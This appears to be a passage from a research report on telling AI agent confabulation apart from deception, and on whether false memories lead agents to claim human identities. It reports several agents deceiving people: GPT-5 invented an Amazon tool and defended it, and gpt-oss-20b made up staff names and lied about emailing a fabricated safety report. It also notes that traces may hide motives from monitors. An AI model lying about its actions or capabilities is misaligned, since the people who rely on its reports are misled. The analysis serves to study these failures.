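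Training can improve models' explanations of their own behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned priorities. The models' reports of those priorities correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the ones that drove their choices. Untrained models couldn't guess them. But the trained models may have learned their priorities as facts during training and recalled them without observing their own decisions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found evidence that models trained to explain themselves draw on their own internal workings. According to *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a trained model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behavior that its training examples don't reflect. So confabulation may not be inevitable, but a developer shouldn't assume that an agent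 without such training can explain itself.

### Do models show choice blindness?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the choice blindness experiment on people and models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, and when Wu secretly swapped some of their choices, they missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also asked 15 models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one and asked what made it better. DeepSeek-V3 rejected one response as unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it praised the same response as focused and clear.

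Nine of the 15 models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. Wu then removed the reasons the models had given for their choices, leaving only the choices. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also did significantly worse, though six still almost never accepted the statement. This suggests that some models had been checking the false statement against their written reasons.

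It is less clear that the models forgot or misremembered their choices. The choices were still in their context, and the question asked them to defend the other response, so some models may have been going along with the request. An agent that accepts a false account of its past may likewise be deferring to the person who gave it. Models do give way easily. When Wu stated their choices correctly but openly pressed them to change their minds, the median acceptance rate among 13 models was 91.4%.

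### Three fabrications at Andon Labs

By August 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in offices. In its *Safety Report* (2025), the company considers most of the agents' false statements unintentional. Typically, the correct information no longer fits in the context window or the agent doesn't check its claim with a tool, and it apologizes when someone objects. Several other cases looked more like intentional deception.

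An Andon Labs employee asked an agent running GPT-5 how it was using Amazon without a visible browser. GPT-5 said it had a script that logged into the company's Amazon account, put products in the cart and stopped just before payment, but it had no such tool. When the employee asked for more, it described the software and where the login details were kept. The employee then said that the tool didn't seem to exist and asked if GPT-5 was lying. It answered "No deception intended" and said the script wasn't in the visible list of tools because it ran on a separate server. It also gave the tool a name, "amz_cart_stager", and listed five inputs. When the employee threatened to replace or shut down the agent and asked whether it was completely sure, GPT-5 didn't answer, but offered to stop preparing carts and send product links instead.

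Andon Labs presents this as deception to please a customer, and that may be right. But the story's growing detail is weak evidence of deception, because the employee kept asking for details. The opening question also assumed that GPT-5 was already using Amazon in this way. An agent that didn't know the answer could have accepted that assumption and built a story around it, as o3 did when it claimed to have run code on a laptop.

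Another agent ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. When a customer asked who made sure that prices were fair, it described a nonexistent pricing team of four people with different roles. When the customer asked for their names, the agent wrote in its reasoning trace that it didn't have any and shouldn't fabricate real ones. It considered using placeholders, then picked four ordinary names and told the customer they belonged to actual staff.

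In the third case, someone asked gpt-oss-20b for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. In a long and contradictory trace, the agent wrote that it didn't have the file, that it might generate a sample, and that it could assume a report existed. It also wrote, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." It then gave the user a made-up link and a summary in which the machine had passed its inspection after some worn hinges were repaired, and said it had emailed the document.

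The agent lied in that reply when it claimed to have sent the email, since it had just written that it couldn't send one. It also lied about retrieving the report. What it said about the hinges is closer to bullshit, because it had no information about their condition and made up a detail that would make the report more convincing. The difference hardly matters to someone who relies on the report to decide whether the machine is safe.

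### A test for telling them apart

To tell confabulation from deception, it helps to ask whether the reasoning trace shows that the agent knew the truth, whether the agent keeps to its story despite contrary evidence, and whether it acts on the story even to its own disadvantage.

| Fabrication | Knowledge of the truth in the trace | Response to contrary evidence | Costly action | Likely explanation |
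|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's Amazon tool | No trace published | Defended the story, then offered to stop using the tool | None reported | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b's pricing team | No trace published for this reply | Nobody challenged it | None reported | Unclear |
| The team's names | Yes | Nobody challenged them | None reported | Deception |
| The inspection report | Yes | Nobody challenged it | None reported | Deception |

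The best evidence that a false claim is deceptive is a trace in which the model states the truth about that claim just before replying. The trace about names shows that gpt-oss-20b knew it had no names to give, but not whether it believed the pricing team existed. The model may have confabulated the team in one reply and lied about its members in the next.

Defending a story when challenged is much weaker evidence, because honest and dishonest speakers both do it. Models also tend to stick to what they have already said. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model was less likely to change its mind when it was shown its own earlier answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from another model, and the model being tested then changed its mind about a third of the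 time whether or not it could see the answer. A quick apology doesn't prove innocence either, since models that give way under pressure will apologize for almost anything.

Contrary evidence is more useful when it doesn't come from a human objecting. Suppose GPT-5 tries to use its cart tool and gets a "tool not found" error. A confused agent now has a reason to investigate, and might search its tool list or ask for access, but an agent that had made the tool up to please someone would have had little reason to try it.

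This is why an action that sets an agent back is strong evidence that it believes its own story. An agent that believes its story will spend time and money on it, even when nobody is watching. The agents in AI Village spent four days looking for a mailing list that didn't exist, which would have been strange if they were lying about it. The action has to use up something the agent is otherwise trying to save, such as its budget, or slow its progress on its task. An agent that is lying may also do some work to keep up appearances, so work is better evidence when nobody asked about it and nobody was likely to see it.

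GPT-5's last message, which says that someone now needs to click "Place Your Order" for an Apple Watch, is a small clue of this kind. If GPT-5 knew there was no cart, it made the sale depend on a button that didn't exist when it could have sent a link. The message fits a sincere belief slightly better than a lie, but it also fits an agent that was continuing the story without planning ahead.

The test is of little use in some cases. A false reason for a past choice, such as a claim to have carried the 1, may never affect anything the agent does later. An agent may also argue itself into a convenient belief, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did when it decided that the internet was simulated. Such an agent may write down the truth at one step and sincerely deny it fifty steps later. It is better to record what the agent relied on at each step than to choose one label for the whole run.

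### If the trace is incomplete or unfaithful

However, a reasoning trace may not show what a model actually did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces. Anthropic found Claude working backwards from a hinted answer to invent the steps that led to it. Agents at Andon Labs write summaries of their reasoning because some agents' reasoning would otherwise be hidden. The company admits that a more capable model could realize this and keep its real motives out of the summary.

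The objection holds for traces that don't mention the truth, which prove very little because an agent can lie without writing that it is lying. The objection is much less persuasive when a trace does mention the truth.

Suppose a false reply can only be deception or confabulation, and the two are equally likely at first. Suppose also that agents admit the truth in the trace before 30% of deceptive replies and 1% of confabulated ones. By Bayes' rule, finding an admission then raises the probability of deception from 50% to about 97%, while finding none lowers it only to about 41%. These rates are invented, but an admission will be much stronger evidence than its absence as long as agents rarely write down a truth they don't know.

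Reporting information is also different from explaining a decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits this distinction to the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who studied human verbal reports. People can be good at reporting what they were paying attention to and still be bad at explaining why they made a choice. The hint experiments show that models often leave out why they chose an answer. The test for deception needs only the information the agent had, which includes gpt-oss-20b's statement that it couldn't send email. That statement was in the agent's context when the agent wrote the reply, regardless of what process had produced the statement.

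When there is no useful trace, developers can check other records, such as an agent's private notes. Andon Labs tells its agents that nobody else can read their notes, but it does monitor them. If GPT-5 had listed its cart tool in its notes, or planned orders around it, that would suggest it believed it had the tool. A note that staff had to place every Amazon order from a link would suggest it didn't believe this.

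Better still, researchers could restart GPT-5 from just before the first question about Amazon and, in half the replays, add a plain statement that it has no tool for using Amazon. If the story disappeared from those replays, GPT-5 was probably filling a gap in its information. If GPT-5 still told the story, a lack of information would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also let the conversation end, send in a new Amazon order, and watch what the agent does. If the agent often tried to call "amz_cart_stager" when nobody had asked about it, it would be hard to argue that the agent knew the tool didn't exist.

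## How disorientation could lead to identity claims

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes about its computer also affected how it described itself. During a chess tournament among the AI Village agents, it asked the staff for help with "game-breaking bugs" and withdrew when they told it to work around the bugs. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini then appointed itself the tournament's historian and called itself a "Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. Similarly, Claudius claimed to be human only after describing a conversation that never took place.

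These cases suggest that an agent may make false claims about itself because it has lost track of its circumstances. The order of events doesn't prove this, because whatever caused the first mistake may also have caused the later claim.

### Kinds of identity claim

An identity claim is an agent's statement about who or what it is. In most recorded false claims, the agent says that it has a human body or life history, that it is some other model or agent, or that it has a special role, often as the victim of a hostile system.

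Agents sometimes talk as if they were another agent, though they rarely say that they are. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, one as the customer and the other as the seller. Sometimes the customer started talking like the seller, for example by putting together a room package for the hotel to accept. Depending on the model and the setting, agents took on their partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations.

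When an agent claims to be persecuted, only the role it gives itself, such as the unheeded prophet, counts as an identity claim. A statement like "An adversary is working through my computer" is about the agent's surroundings.

| Agent | What it claimed or implied it was | Earlier error about time, surroundings or its past |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius | A human who could deliver orders | Yes, the conversation with Sarah |
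| Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Discord | A person pretending to be Claude | None reported |
| o3 before its release | Someone with a laptop | The false claim to have run code came in the same story |
| Customer agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues | The seller | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A prophet nobody believed | Probably, since the staff put most of its bugs down to misclicks |

Only Claudius clearly made a separate factual error before claiming to be human. No identity claim in the table followed a mistake about the date, and the customer agents had the correct date in their system prompts.

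### The argument

The case for a causal link has five steps:

1. During a run, a model works out what it is partly from the text in its context.
2. Disorientation adds false first-person statements to that text, such as a claim to have visited an office.
3. The model continues as the kind of speaker who would have made those statements.
4. The agent's notes carry the result forward.
5. A small factual error can therefore become a later claim about identity.

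Suppose a shop agent writes "I stopped by the warehouse this morning" when it only received an email from the warehouse. A person could have made that visit. If the model goes on writing as that person, it may offer to do other things a person could do, such as carrying a box upstairs.

### Whether context tells a model what it is

The most direct evidence that disorientation leads to identity claims comes from an experiment with invented life histories. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black left the system prompt empty and put up to 32 questions and answers in the context of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In these answers, the model appeared to have described its own life. The details fitted a particular character, usually a historical figure such as Charles Darwin, but didn't name the character. The researchers then asked the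 model for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, five times each. The more of these answers the context contained, the more often the model replied as the character.

Training also gives a model an identity, which the model expresses consistently when nothing in the context conflicts with it. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three similar questions. With an empty system prompt, or one describing an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When the system prompt gave them a profession, they did so in 36.2%. Some models playing a neurosurgeon described the medical school and residency they had supposedly completed.

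Diep's result is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks because a system prompt, unlike a stray remark in an agent's notes, is an instruction. A model told to be a neurosurgeon may be following that instruction without inferring anything about itself.

An explicit instruction can also help a model keep its trained identity. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised the share of answers that acknowledged being AI from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Claudius's system prompt explicitly identified it as a digital agent, but the published part has no instruction on how Claudius should answer questions about itself.

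Where the identity statement appears may matter as well. Shekkizhar and colleagues told customer agents that they represented only the customer and were not responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash still took on the seller's role in about two thirds of conversations, whatever the wording of the prompt. When each agent had to state its role in every message, the rate among GPT and Claude models fell below 10%. The researchers couldn't test this on Gemini, the model most prone to the problem, for technical reasons, so its effect there is unknown.

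*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests why stating an identity once may not be enough. An agent can state its name, role and limits on different turns without all three ever being active at once. It could then pass a test of whether it remembers what it is and still fail to act accordingly. Claudius, for example, might have correctly answered a question about its system prompt an hour before it promised to deliver an order.

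### Most errors don't suggest a different speaker

The argument applies only if an agent writes something that an AI would be unlikely to say about itself, and most disoriented agents don't. "The goods have arrived", "I already sent the invoice" and "It is 2024" may be false, but an AI could have written any of them. Claudius's claim to have visited Andon's headquarters was unusual among the errors in this report because the visit would have required a body.

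A false date seems more likely to lead a model to claim to be an older model than to claim to be human. There is some evidence that a cue about the period can affect who a model appears to be. Anthropic discusses an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. But training altered that model itself, which a wrong date in an agent's notes doesn't do. There appears to be no record of an agent mistaking the year and then claiming to be an earlier model.

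Disorientation adds false first-person statements to the context, but only a small share of them could lead the model to continue as someone else.

### Continuing as whoever said it

A single line can sometimes change what a model says about itself. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began the model's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model finished the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal for dangerous AIs in thought experiments and fiction, then reasoned about keeping it hidden. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. The model more likely filled in what an AI with a secret would say.

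The half sentence in that test already presupposed a secret, which made it hard for the model not to invent one. An agent can more easily object to a finished sentence in its notes. Claude's answer to the user was also ordinary, so the invented goal had little further effect.

It helps to treat the model's guess about who is speaking as a probability and update it by Bayes' rule, as with the year.

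Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000 that the speaker is human, and a remark about visiting an office is 100 times likelier to come from a human than from an AI. One such remark raises the probability of a human speaker to about 1%. Two raise it to 50%, and three to 99%, if the model treats each remark as independent evidence. These numbers are invented, and language models may not calculate anything like this, but the example shows how an agent could ignore one false memory and yet claim to be human after three. The pattern also fits the results from Sturgeon and colleagues, where more false answers led to more replies in character.

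An agent shouldn't count its own remarks as evidence about who is speaking. If it invented the visit to defend an earlier invention, the visit adds no new evidence. But once the remark is in its notes, it looks the same as a record of a real event, so an agent that defends one false memory by inventing two more could in effect persuade itself that they are true.

Bayes' rule also shows why this might not happen. AI models are known for making things up, so a model may judge that a confused AI is about as likely as a person to write about the visit. The remark then doesn't change the model's estimate of whether the writer is a person. That may be why Claudius's story about the snack conference wasn't followed by any reported claim to be human.

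Even a model that has taken on a character's identity may not fully adopt the character's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 300 in-character answers for each of their figures. The model then gave the figure's identity 98.4% of the time, but it maintained the figure's outdated scientific and other beliefs only 14.2% of the time when challenged. A probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether it treats a statement as true, suggested that the model still mostly represented those beliefs as false.

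Claudius seems to have been more stubborn than this, since it resisted customers who told it that it had no body. But Llama often withdrew a belief while staying in character. An agent could likewise admit that it never visited the office but keep talking as a person, so correcting the original error might not restore its usual identity.

### How long a change of character lasts

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' activations as they answered 240 questions. They also recorded the activations when the models answered as themselves. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

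$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{characters}}$$

The further a model's activations lie along $v$, the more it is behaving as an ordinary assistant.

The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which other AI models played the user, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of models. The models moved only slightly from the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but much further when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss whether AI is self-aware.

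Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the latest user message than on where the model was before. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

Ordinary questions can bring a model back toward the assistant end. In one example, a user told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker who helped with insider trading, and it did. Questions about its background moved it further from the assistant end, and requests for practical explanations moved it back. After enough of these requests, it refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

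This is evidence against the idea that a false memory will keep an agent in a new character for days. A shop agent mostly gets messages about stock and prices, which should keep returning it to its usual role. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a user's latest message usually responds to what the model just said, so it also reflects the earlier conversation. The models tested were also smaller than the leading ones and had no notes.

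Notes could keep a false character going by bringing the same false statement back into the context every time the agent reads them. In *MemDoctor*, most of the planted errors survived to the end of the conversation, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that rely on their memories without checking them. These findings explain how the statement could last, but no experiment appears to have tested whether the character returns each time the agent rereads it.

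### Agents that got lost and never claimed to be human

Many disoriented agents don't claim to be anyone else. In the best-known Vending-Bench failures, no agent claimed to be human, and Gemini 2.0 Flash described itself as a weary agent even when it wrote in the third person. Claude Mythos 5 was wrong about the whole internet but still correctly identified itself as an AI doing an exercise.

The Geminis in AI Village are an even better test because they ran for so long. Gemini 2.5 Pro once imagined a chat icon on its toolbar and imagined receiving messages through it. When it clicked there, a calculator opened, and it reported this as the "chat-to-calculator bug". Gemini 3 Pro believed it was in a "simulated 2025" and suspected it was being tested. Kozobarich and Horwitz say that outside the Village, Gemini 3 is easily confused about its own identity, but they don't report either model claiming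 to be human.

This is strong evidence that disorientation doesn't usually lead to such claims. It is much weaker evidence that it never does, because few of these errors implied a human speaker. As an invented example, if one in 20 false beliefs implied a body, and one in 20 of those led to a claim to be human, only one in 400 false beliefs would lead to that claim. A collection of 50 false beliefs would then have an 88% chance of including none that did. A rate that low would still matter to a company running thousands of agents.

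### Did the character change first?

The argument may also have the order backward. A model might first drift into a human character and then invent the memories such a person would have.

Lu and colleagues produced this sequence deliberately. They gave models occupations, such as economist or debugger, that models normally take on while still acknowledging that they are AI. Then they shifted the models' activations away from the assistant end of the axis. When asked its name, an unmodified Qwen playing a debugger said it was Qwen, while the modified version said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Another modified Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. The context contained none of these memories, so the change of character produced them.

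Qwen was the most likely to adopt a human character, Llama adopted human and nonhuman characters about equally often, and Google's Gemma usually adopted a nonhuman one. Differences like these may explain why Claudius claimed to be a man in a blazer while the Geminis still described themselves as embattled software, but nobody has tested either of those models this way.

Claudius's behavior is compatible with this account. Anthropic writes that after Claudius described signing a contract in person, it "seemed to snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human." That puts the false memory before the obvious change. But the drift could have started earlier, and the conversation with Sarah could have been its first symptom. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) warns that an agent may invent childhood memories while sounding articulate and in character, so fluent messages before March 31 wouldn't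 rule out earlier drift.

The Gemini models may be a clearer example of character coming before disorientation. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 Pro described writing blog posts as a mission to infiltrate the industry, and tidying its inbox as a "war of attrition". Nothing had gone wrong in either case. A model that already talks like this could easily interpret a misclick as an attack.

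Anthropic could test this explanation by replaying the Claudius log and measuring Sonnet 3.7's position on an equivalent axis at each step. If the model had moved well away from its usual position before it first mentioned Sarah, then the false memory didn't start the change. Anthropic would have to compare these measurements with the model's position on ordinary days in the shop, because a model running a shop under another name may always be some distance from the default.

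### A common cause, or a performance?

Something else could have caused both the false memories and the identity claim. In Claudius's case, it could have been the quarrel with Backlund, since Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations cause drift, although their users were distressed rather than rude. The length of the run could also have been the cause. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents typically took on their partner's role around the eighth turn, without a false memory triggering it.

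That finding is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation length than it seems. The conversations usually ended within about ten turns, so the two sides were often settling the deal at the eighth turn. A customer who sums up the booking at that point may sound like a hotel clerk for reasons unrelated to the conversation's length.

Training could also make a model prone to several kinds of error at once. Google DeepMind's evidence against a single underlying "Gemini-ness" counts somewhat against this, but the team didn't study identity claims, and two habits can share a cause even if a third has a different one.

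Another possibility is that a cue in the context, such as the date April 1, prompts the model to role-play. Diep found that models do this readily. Changing the neurosurgeon prompt from "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" reduced the share of answers that acknowledged being AI from 22.7% to 12.4%. But an agent that is role-playing should still rely on the facts when it plans.

The date fits Claudius's behavior poorly for the reasons given earlier, but something else could have been the cue, such as a shop owner's name, an employee's teasing or the false memory itself. These explanations can also combine. A quarrel might cause a slight drift, the drift might produce a false memory, and the memory might then make the drift worse.

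### Two runs that differ by one line

Suppose two copies of a shop agent are running on a Wednesday in May. They have the same model, the same history and the same system prompt, which says that they are AI and that human staff can carry things. Their notes are also the same, except that a researcher has added one false line to the first agent's notes: "Tuesday: I drove to the supplier's office and signed the new contract." A customer asks both agents whether someone could bring a box of lemons to the third floor.

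| Explanation | What should happen over many repeats |
|---|---|
| The false memory changes the character | The agent with the added line offers to carry the lemons more often |
| The character changes first | Both offer about equally often, because the researcher wrote the line and no change of character produced it |
| A common cause produces both | Both offer about equally often, and more often if the researcher also gives both a quarrel or a much longer history |
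| The date prompts a performance | Both offer about equally often in May, and more often on April 1 |

A higher rate for the agent with the added line would show that false memories are not only a symptom. It wouldn't rule out a performance, because the agent might treat the line as a joke and play along. The agent's next action would help distinguish a performance from a real mistake. If it offers to bring the lemons and then books a member of staff to do it, it is still planning around what it can do, whereas if it tells the staff they aren't needed, it is planning as if it had a body.

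The agent might also make its mistake through ordinary reasoning. It could read that it drove on Tuesday and conclude, without changing character, that it must be able to carry boxes. The false memory would still have caused the claim, but through a mistaken inference rather than in the way the five-step argument describes.

### An experiment that would decide

A proper test would need many runs and at least three groups. In one group, the agent's notes contain a false first-person memory that requires a body, such as "I drove to the supplier." In another, they contain a false third-person statement, such as "A courier named Dana drove to the supplier." In the control group, they contain a true line of about the same length. The third-person group matters because false or surprising information might disturb an agent even when it isn't about the agent.

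All the agents would then do the same ordinary work, including a few requests that might tempt them to offer physical help. Graders who don't know which group a run belongs to would count new identity claims, such as an offer to carry lemons or a remark about being tired after the drive. They shouldn't count repetitions of the planted line, because those would raise the first group's score by design.

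At the end, the researchers could ask each agent directly whether it is an AI or a human. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) defines such questions as ones whose answers settle what the speaker is without further inference. They should come last because they may remind the agent of what it is. If an agent offered to carry boxes but answered the direct question correctly, that would show it could recall its identity but wasn't using it when it made the offer.

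Identity claims are probably rare, so the experiment has to be large. Suppose 1% of runs in the control group contain one, and the first-person memory raises that to 5%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.95\big]}{(0.05 - 0.01)^2} \approx 280$$

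That would give about 3 claims in the control group and 14 in the first-person group. The three groups together would need about 840 runs. Comparing the first-person group with each of the other two gives two chances of a false positive, and a standard correction raises the total to about 1,020 runs. If the true rates were 0.1% and 0.5%, each group would need about 2,900 runs even without the correction.

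The researchers could save agents partway through a run and continue each copy for a few hours, since repeating a month in a shop that many times would be impractical. They should use many different starting points, because 840 copies restarted from the afternoon of March 31 would all share the same quarrel. The results would reveal a lot about Claudius but little about agents in general.

A clear rise in identity claims in the first-person group alone would be good evidence for the argument. If claims rose just as much in the third-person group, the cause would be false or odd information in general, not the agent inferring its identity from statements about itself. If claims didn't rise in any group, one line might be too little to have an effect, and the researchers could try three. Even if a group of 280 runs produced no claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

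With an open model, researchers could also check whether the effect works through a change of character. Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from its usual position. At selected layers of the model, it replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position along the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. A model above the limit is unaffected, and one below it moves back up to the limit. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious character by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. If capping also stopped agents with a false memory from offering to carry boxes, the memory probably worked by shifting the character. If they still offered, they were more likely reasoning from the note.

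### The closest existing study

The experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues comes closest, because it also put false first-person statements in the context and counted later replies about identity. Of its two controls, one replaced the life history with neutral facts of the same length, and the other mixed facts from several characters. Neither reproduced the small internal shift toward a character's beliefs that the life histories caused, which suggests that the statements have to fit together as one person's life to cause it.

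That is a much stronger push than Claudius got. Its conversation, phone call and contract signing didn't identify a particular person. Its system prompt described it as a digital agent, whereas Llama's was empty. Llama also had no tools or work to do, and its false memories were recent answers in a chat rather than lines in its notes. The researchers didn't include a comparison group with equally false statements about someone else.

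The study therefore shows that enough consistent false memories can change a model's stated identity, at least when nothing else in the context contradicts the new one. It doesn't show that one false memory can do so in a working agent with a clear system prompt. An inexpensive first step, before paying for a thousand runs, would be to repeat the existing experiment with such a prompt and with the life history reduced to one or two remarks in a notes file.
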